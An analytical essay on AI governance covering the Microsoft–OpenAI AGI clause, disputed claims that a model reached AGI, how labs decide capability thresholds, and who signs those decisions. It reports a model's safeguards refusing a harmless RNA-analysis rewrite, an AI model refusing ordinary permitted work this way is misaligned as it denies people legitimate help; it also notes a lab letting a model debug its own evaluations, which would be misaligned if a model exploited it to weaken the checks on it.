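Under the original terms, OpenAI decided whether AGI had been reached and stood to gain from declaring that it had. A declaration would have let it withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft, which could have lost access immediately, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. But OpenAI also had a reason not to declare AGI, since it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

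The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is a strange measure of intelligence, since a very profitable narrow product might pass it, but it makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft, one of those investors, would not lose the technology until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay them all in full. The test also required judgement, because someone would have to forecast what the systems could earn.

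OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on October 28, 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare when AGI had been reached, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut off Microsoft's access to them.

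Several terms of the agreement still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its position as the only cloud provider offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would also end with AGI. An early declaration therefore favoured OpenAI on most points, but it would also have lifted a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

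The panel was a check on OpenAI, which had the stronger motive to declare AGI too early, but it could not prevent a late declaration because the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. Outsiders could not judge whether the panel would do its job well because, as The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, the companies had published no definition, criteria or list of members. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "not a super useful term", and his Microsoft counterpart, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

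On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the deal. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. The rate is 20 percent of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights.

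The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads its phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge concluded the same. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop, while OpenAI gained a limit on those payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider.

### Musk's request to a court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI, tried to get a judge to decide whether AGI had been reached. On February 29, 2024, he sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court and asked, among other things, for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence.

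In his complaint, Musk cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. He also argued that OpenAI's board, which had changed after a leadership crisis in November 2023, could not decide independently whether AGI had been reached. This worry was reasonable, because the board's decision would affect OpenAI's largest commercial relationship. But Musk also had an interest, since a ruling in his favour would have hurt two competitors of his own company, xAI.

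The judge would first have had to choose a definition. The complaint described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human's. GPT-4 could meet that definition more easily than the one in OpenAI's Charter. Musk withdrew the suit on June 11, 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. In August he filed a new case in federal court, which centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity.

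### "Welcome to the AGI era"

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios).

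News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had made the claim. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, whereas *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) said that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it that. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Had he said this in March, Microsoft would presumably have wanted a clearer answer.

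Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Hours later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

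Brockman did point to one result, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that second setup, at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

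ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and don't capture how open-ended the real world is. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

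The three definitions don't settle the matter for Astra either. Its published benchmark results, such as 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, don't show what share of economically valuable work it could do better than people. Astra may well be a Competent AGI on the Google DeepMind grid, but the grid has no pass mark to check this against. It would probably fall short of 100 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because long-term memory storage counts for a tenth of the score and, as Forrester observes, Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends.

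Forrester, a consultancy, nevertheless declared that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. The criteria are self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and the first stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester deserves some credit for setting its criteria in advance, but a system that needs close supervision is much less autonomous than the "highly autonomous" systems the Charter describes.

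OpenAI could still benefit from claiming AGI. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here. Under the April terms, OpenAI could say it had reached AGI without losing anything or needing a panel to agree.

### Whether anyone can adjudicate AGI

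Rebecca Johnson, who researches AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she sees no stable definition or measure to judge it by. If she is right, a judge or a panel would probably do no better. Aguilera Briones adds that more evidence about capabilities may not end the disagreement, because the rival definitions measure different things and reflect different values. Someone who cares about jobs and someone who cares about human-like learning could watch the same model for years and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

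A contract can depend on whether AGI has been reached if the two parties accept a definition of AGI or a procedure whose result binds them. Courts and arbitrators regularly decide whether someone acted "reasonably" without a settled theory of reasonableness. Microsoft and OpenAI had both a contractual definition and a panel. If the panel had verified AGI, the revenue share would have ended even if all other experts disagreed.

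This reply relies on a procedure that the companies abandoned before using, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Dropping it doesn't prove that the panel would have failed, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and said the new deal offered "greater predictability". But the companies knew their private definition and still preferred to replace it with calendar dates and a cap on payments. This suggests that they thought the risk of a panel verdict was worth making concessions to avoid, even if they believed the panel could reach one.

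Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote any given definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks the certification, and who can revise the definition. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI improved the checking by adding the panel, but they kept the power to revise the deal and used it six months later. That is normal for a private contract, where the parties can release each other from any term. If reaching AGI triggered a legal duty, a company could not remove that duty by agreement with a business partner. The legislature would have to supply a definition precise enough to apply and a named body to apply it, neither of which the companies ever published.

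## How much evidence it takes to say a threshold has been reached

Company safety levels have published thresholds, unlike the Microsoft contract, but a published threshold doesn't determine how much evidence a company needs to say a model has reached it. Testing often shows neither that a model has reached the threshold nor that it hasn't. In August, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

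A company needs a default. Under a rule-in standard, the higher tier applies only once somebody has shown that the model reaches the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, it applies unless somebody has shown that the model falls short.

| Finding | Tier under a rule-in standard | Tier under a rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to have reached the threshold | Higher | Higher |
| Not ruled out | Lower | Higher |
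| Shown not to have reached it | Lower | Lower |

The default matters only in the middle row, where most of the hard cases fall. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic chose a rule-out standard, under which it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a system as having reached a tier because nobody can rule it out. Anthropic expected that it might do this for a "substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

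### From a threshold in words to a determination

Under the same policy, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was different enough to need full testing. A model met that standard if it performed as well as the last fully tested model would have with four times the training computation, or if six months of improvements in prompting and tools had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it could not measure these improvements.

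Full testing started with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and which obstacle it would help them overcome. Somebody has to judge which obstacle matters most, and even good tests reveal little if they target the wrong one. Anthropic admitted in 2026 that it had a limited understanding of the people it was worried about at its higher weapons threshold, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

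Evaluators also use proxy tests as substitutes for a real attack. They choose the tasks and decide what score would be reassuring, but the tests become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

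A low score is informative only if testers tried hard enough to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. The 2025 policy required tests on versions of the model without safety training, and testers had to consider the tools and extra training available to a realistic attacker. They still had to judge when to stop. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one test more than doubled when an experimental scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, replaced the standard one.

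A human-uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. The organisers decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and how large a difference counts as meaningful help. Experts may also judge whether the plans people produce with the model would work. Someone then has to weigh conflicting results.

The last step is to add a safety margin, because people may find better ways to use a model after testing. Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. An earlier version had required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later conceded that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques.

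### What thirty failures show

Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 30 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest success rate that the test leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Even if every attempt in the test fails, the true success rate could therefore be nearly 10 percent. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 299 failures and no successes to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1 percent. That is feasible for an automated test, but not for a laboratory trial that takes weeks per person.

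The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the task resembles the real one, and that the testers elicited the model's abilities well. If they used the model badly, 299 failures would mostly measure their skill at using it.

### When a small probability is enough

A separate calculation concerns how likely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before the higher tier is worth its cost. Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as applying safeguards that turn out to be needless. Call the cost of needless safeguards 1, and let q be the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Staying in the lower tier then has an expected cost of 50q, while moving to the higher tier has an expected cost of 1 − q. The higher tier is the cheaper choice when

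50q > 1 − q, or q > 1/51, which is about 2 percent.

The line depends heavily on the ratio. It moves to about 9 percent with a ratio of 10, and to about 0.1 percent with a ratio of 1,000. It also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half the harm, the original 2 percent becomes nearly 4 percent.

This 2 percent is the probability that a model is dangerous, while the nearly 10 percent from the thirty failures is an upper limit on how often the model succeeds at a task, so the two are not comparable. To calculate the probability of danger from test results, evaluators also need an estimate of how likely the model was to be dangerous before they tested it.

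Suppose a model either succeeds 10 percent of the time, which would make it dangerous, or never succeeds. Thirty failures without a success would lower an initial suspicion that it is dangerous from 50 percent to about 4 percent, or from 20 percent to about 1 percent. The higher tier is still justified at 4 percent but not at 1 percent, so two careful evaluators could accept the same results, agree on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and still choose different tiers.

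### Claude Opus 4 and the novice trial

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests included uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, questioning by experts, virology problems and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which it assessed in the same document, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

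*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began in late June and gave novices in a real laboratory access to Opus 4, among other models. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

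The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques. They worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

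Models of this generation outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice, because experts write the questions in technical language and a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

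The trial still left open the possibility that the models helped. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

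The trial's main weakness was that so few people completed the central tasks. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to do so. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is much closer to leaving open the possibility that the threshold has been reached than to showing that it hasn't.

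Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model's test scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

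None of the 16 thought that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher with the tools that were available or soon would be, although some thought it could with powerful enough tools. Anthropic determined that the model had not reached the threshold but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The opinions of 16 colleagues are much weaker evidence than 16 independent tests, because the colleagues share tools, experiences and an employer.

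Another weakness in the testing was that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software for its evaluations. The company found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals and did not think this posed a significant risk. But it expected the problem to grow as staff accept code they don't fully understand.

Whether Opus 4.6 was judged to have reached the research threshold made little practical difference. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to provide ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and to make a written case that the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report intended to meet the second requirement anyway, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement.

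Anthropic was less cautious about the higher weapons threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. In an expert trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made critical errors that produced unworkable protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling it out. Its own rule-out standard arguably called for the higher tier. However, Anthropic had left the ASL-4 protections for that tier largely undefined, so it could not simply apply them as it had applied the ASL-3 protections.

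Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews AI companies' safety documents, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was "breaking down". Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy, explaining that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that the science of evaluation could not establish whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

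### The biology determinations of late 2026

The new policy has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the open question was whether they had reached CB-2.

On May 26 Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold, saying the change would make it better track the threat of concern. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the old description covered models that could significantly help threat actors in general, while the new one covers only models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He called this "a strictly harder threshold to pass".

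In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old description of CB-2, as Mowshowitz gives it, that would have nearly amounted to finding that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same classification on September 22, CB-1 but not CB-2. Part of the argument was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had placed below CB-2, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 there. Comparisons like this save a lot of work, but they carry over any mistake in the earlier determination. A series of modest improvements can also add up to a large one.

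Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biology results, which came from teams working with the model on research scenarios. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria).

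Some of these results look like a large advance. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

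Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Without such a number, he argued, staff collect a lot of data and then decide on "vibes". He expects someone to eventually overcome the models' current failings and produce a sudden improvement, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This seems right about the method, at least judging by the quoted results. The case that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 depends on its persistent weaknesses in judgement, and a better scaffold or a more skilled team might compensate for those without any change to the model. A test that used last month's methods would miss that. This doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had already reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks the chance that it had is small.

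### The case for precaution

The simplest argument for precautionary classification is that if a missed danger would be far worse than needless safeguards, a company should not wait until it is confident that the danger exists. Waiting is also less reversible, because a company can quickly relax a filter but cannot recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them.

Taking precautions also gives a company practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started preparing its ASL-3 protections before any model needed them. Launching Opus 4 with these protections allowed Anthropic to refine them early.

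I think the strongest argument for a rule-out standard is about incentives. Under a rule-in standard, a company that tests carelessly finds little and keeps the lighter duties. Under a rule-out standard, the same company cannot show that its model is safe, so it has to accept the heavier duties. This gives it a reason to pay for good tests, but also a reason to be too easily satisfied by them.

### Cost, labels and the missing exit

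Part of the burden of precaution falls on people with harmless projects. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and expected them to trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Biologists can be affected much more than this average suggests. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to help rewrite a widely used program for analysing RNA data in another programming language. The safeguards immediately rejected the request and offered a weaker model.

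*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The company did this without moving the model to a lower tier, so many of the earlier blocks probably came from imprecise filters rather than from precaution itself. Virologists and toxicologists still faced blocks unless they could get access to a less restricted version.

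Another objection is that precaution makes the labels less informative. "ASL-3" on Opus 4 meant that Anthropic had not ruled out a danger, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the company had found one. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it has complained that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case".

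Companies could fix much of this by publishing what they found separately from how they are treating the model, for example "not ruled out, treated as High". OpenAI came close to this with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that tier.

The lack of a rule for lifting protections is harder to fix. When Anthropic announced Opus 4's protections in May 2025, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded the model had not reached the threshold, but it did not specify in the announcement what evidence would be enough. The novice trial might have provided some, since it included Opus 4 with the filters off and found no significant benefit on its main measure. But people could cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent completion rates to argue for lifting the protections, or the possible 2.62-fold benefit to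 argue for keeping them. To settle that argument, Anthropic would have had to decide before the trial how small a benefit would return the model to the lower tier.

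## Who makes the decision inside AI companies

Under Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, July 2026), two people decide which capability tier an AI system has reached: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, other people write and debate the assessment before the decision is made, and the board mostly gets involved afterwards.

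### Anthropic, from draft to signature

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify those dangers. Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the staff's criticisms.

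The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In a race between developers, that argument could justify almost anything, so there is good reason to require the extra approval. But the policy doesn't specify who determines whether the comparison played a "major role" in the decision, and it leaves judgement calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

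The whole sequence applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic writes less often than it releases models. When a model comes out between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the deployment decisions. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, the company has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before using them internally. Even so, the board could receive the full case for a model months after customers started using it. The Trust gets regular briefings on training and test results, which partly makes up for this delay.

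The policy also doesn't cover what happens if Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. It gives the decision to both of them, so presumably either can block a release by refusing to sign. If so, the officer is the only person other than Amodei who can veto a release alone. However, the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, and the veto is much weaker if Amodei can replace the officer.

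### A determination in a share prospectus

In November 2026 Anthropic made a determination about its threshold for automated research, which it can meet in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

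Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

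Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus passage, Anthropic attributes the determination to "we" without naming an office, and it doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. In an earlier amendment, from November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

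Companies have a decent reason to let forecasts count. Benchmark trends show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will decide too late. But a forecast depends more on the person making it than a test score does, and outsiders have less to check, so who signed off matters a lot for this threshold in particular.

### OpenAI, from test result to launch

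Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the first document is a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company.

If the group determines that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, what protections would prevent it, and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or conclude that they are inadequate and propose stronger ones. It must keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

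The group only advises the chief executive or their designee, who can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. It appoints members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who keeps objecting to leadership's decisions needs leadership's goodwill to stay in the group.

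OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that sits above leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can also reverse a decision or order a different course. On paper, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's policy gives its board, although any company's board can normally overrule its executives. But OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes" and does not require that the committee be told of each decision before launch.

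The process can move quickly. OpenAI reached its August determination about Astra one night, based on test results from "the past few days" and expert opinion, and published it the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

That announcement and the opening of OpenAI's September statement that Astra had reached the tier both use "we" without identifying who decided. Readers can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group proposed the classification and leadership accepted it, or whether the two disagreed for a while.

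The group also depends on the people who produce its evidence, and leadership controls their resources. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remains. Whichever account is right, the framework doesn't guarantee the team a minimum size or budget, so a reorganisation could weaken the group's advice even if the procedure stayed the same.

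### The two procedures compared

| | Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the assessment | Experts on staff | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report |
| Advises | Other staff, and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
| Internal veto | Probably the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors | None beforehand, but the board can reverse a decision |
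| Informed | Board and Trust, promptly after approval | Board's Safety and Security Committee, which can ask for reports |
| Deadline | A Risk Report every three to six months; 30 days for a significantly riskier internal model | Before each covered release, with no fixed number of days |
| Publication | Risk Report, with the existence of each redaction disclosed | Results and reasoning for major releases, sometimes redacted or summarised |
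| Route for staff dissent | Comments that reach the board with the report; anonymous or named reports of noncompliance | The company's Raising Concerns Policy; a summary of results and advice on request |

Google's framework doesn't identify who makes the decision. Meta's February 2025 framework left release approval to a leadership team whose members it did not name. Both companies may have careful processes, but outsiders can't find out whether the person who accepts the risk also runs the product.

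### The case for insiders

People usually argue that companies should decide because only insiders have the access and knowledge, and much of this is true. When OpenAI reached its August conclusion, Astra was unreleased and the results were a few days old. An outside body would have needed to know that the model existed, get secure access to it and learn to use it well. Some evidence is also hard to hand over, such as the impressions of the 16 Anthropic employees who had worked with Claude Opus 4.6.

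Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public version of its August report because, in its words as quoted by Zinner, such information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing everything would speed up the race that the thresholds are supposed to guard against.

The experts who run the tests have the most direct knowledge, but neither company lets them decide. The chief executive relies largely on a report that someone else wrote, as an outside decider would. A report good enough for a chief executive is probably good enough for a qualified outsider who can ask the same follow-up questions. The company also chooses who has access to the information, so it can include outsiders. Anthropic shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and METR had access to the unredacted text when it reviewed the August report's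 section on automated research.

The need for speed is a good reason to let insiders move a model into a higher tier on their own authority, overnight if necessary, as OpenAI did. But a company rarely has to decide overnight that a model falls short of a threshold, which is the decision that allows a launch with lighter safeguards. The insiders' advantage is therefore a strong argument for having them supply the facts and raise the alarm, but a weak one for letting them decide that a model falls short. American biosafety rules already divide the work roughly this way.

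### The people who answer for the launch

The objection to letting insiders decide is that the person who signs the determination is also responsible for the launch date. A chief executive who finds that a model has reached a higher tier may have to delay a product, pay for more security, or explain to customers why the model refuses their requests. Even a requirement that doesn't delay anything can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

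In the November 17, 2026 version of its prospectus, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That plan is very close to what the automated research threshold describes, so Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer are supposed to recognise the danger in something that investors are paying the company to achieve.

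They apparently did recognise it, since the company announced, a week before that version of the prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Insiders have also held back products. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI also gave something up when it paused some internal work on Astra in August. These cases are good evidence against the cynical view that a company will always find its own model harmless.

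Announced delays are weaker evidence that the procedures work. A chief executive who can start a pause can usually end it as well. In April Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it, but the policy sets no conditions for ending such a pause. People outside the company also don't hear about delays that the experts wanted and leadership refused, so counting the announced ones reveals little about how often leaders keep to a launch date against the experts' advice.

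### How far the internal checks go

A second signature helps if the second person is free to refuse. Anthropic does better here than OpenAI, whose advisory group's sign-off is not required. Besides approving reports, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and oversees whether its implementation gets enough resources. But the officer is an employee, and nothing in the policy protects their position if they refuse shortly before a launch.

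The boards are less involved in the product. The Trust's power over a majority of Anthropic's board seats is a serious check, because the trustees don't gain when the shares go up. However, the chief executive also sits on the board, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A board like that could probably stop a reckless chief executive, but it is less likely to notice that a biology test used the wrong comparison group.

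Staff are the people who would notice a mistake. At Anthropic, their criticisms go to the board and the Trust with the report, so the directors can learn of the experts' objections even if the chief executive wasn't persuaded by them. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but its framework has no comparable rule for sending individual objections upwards.

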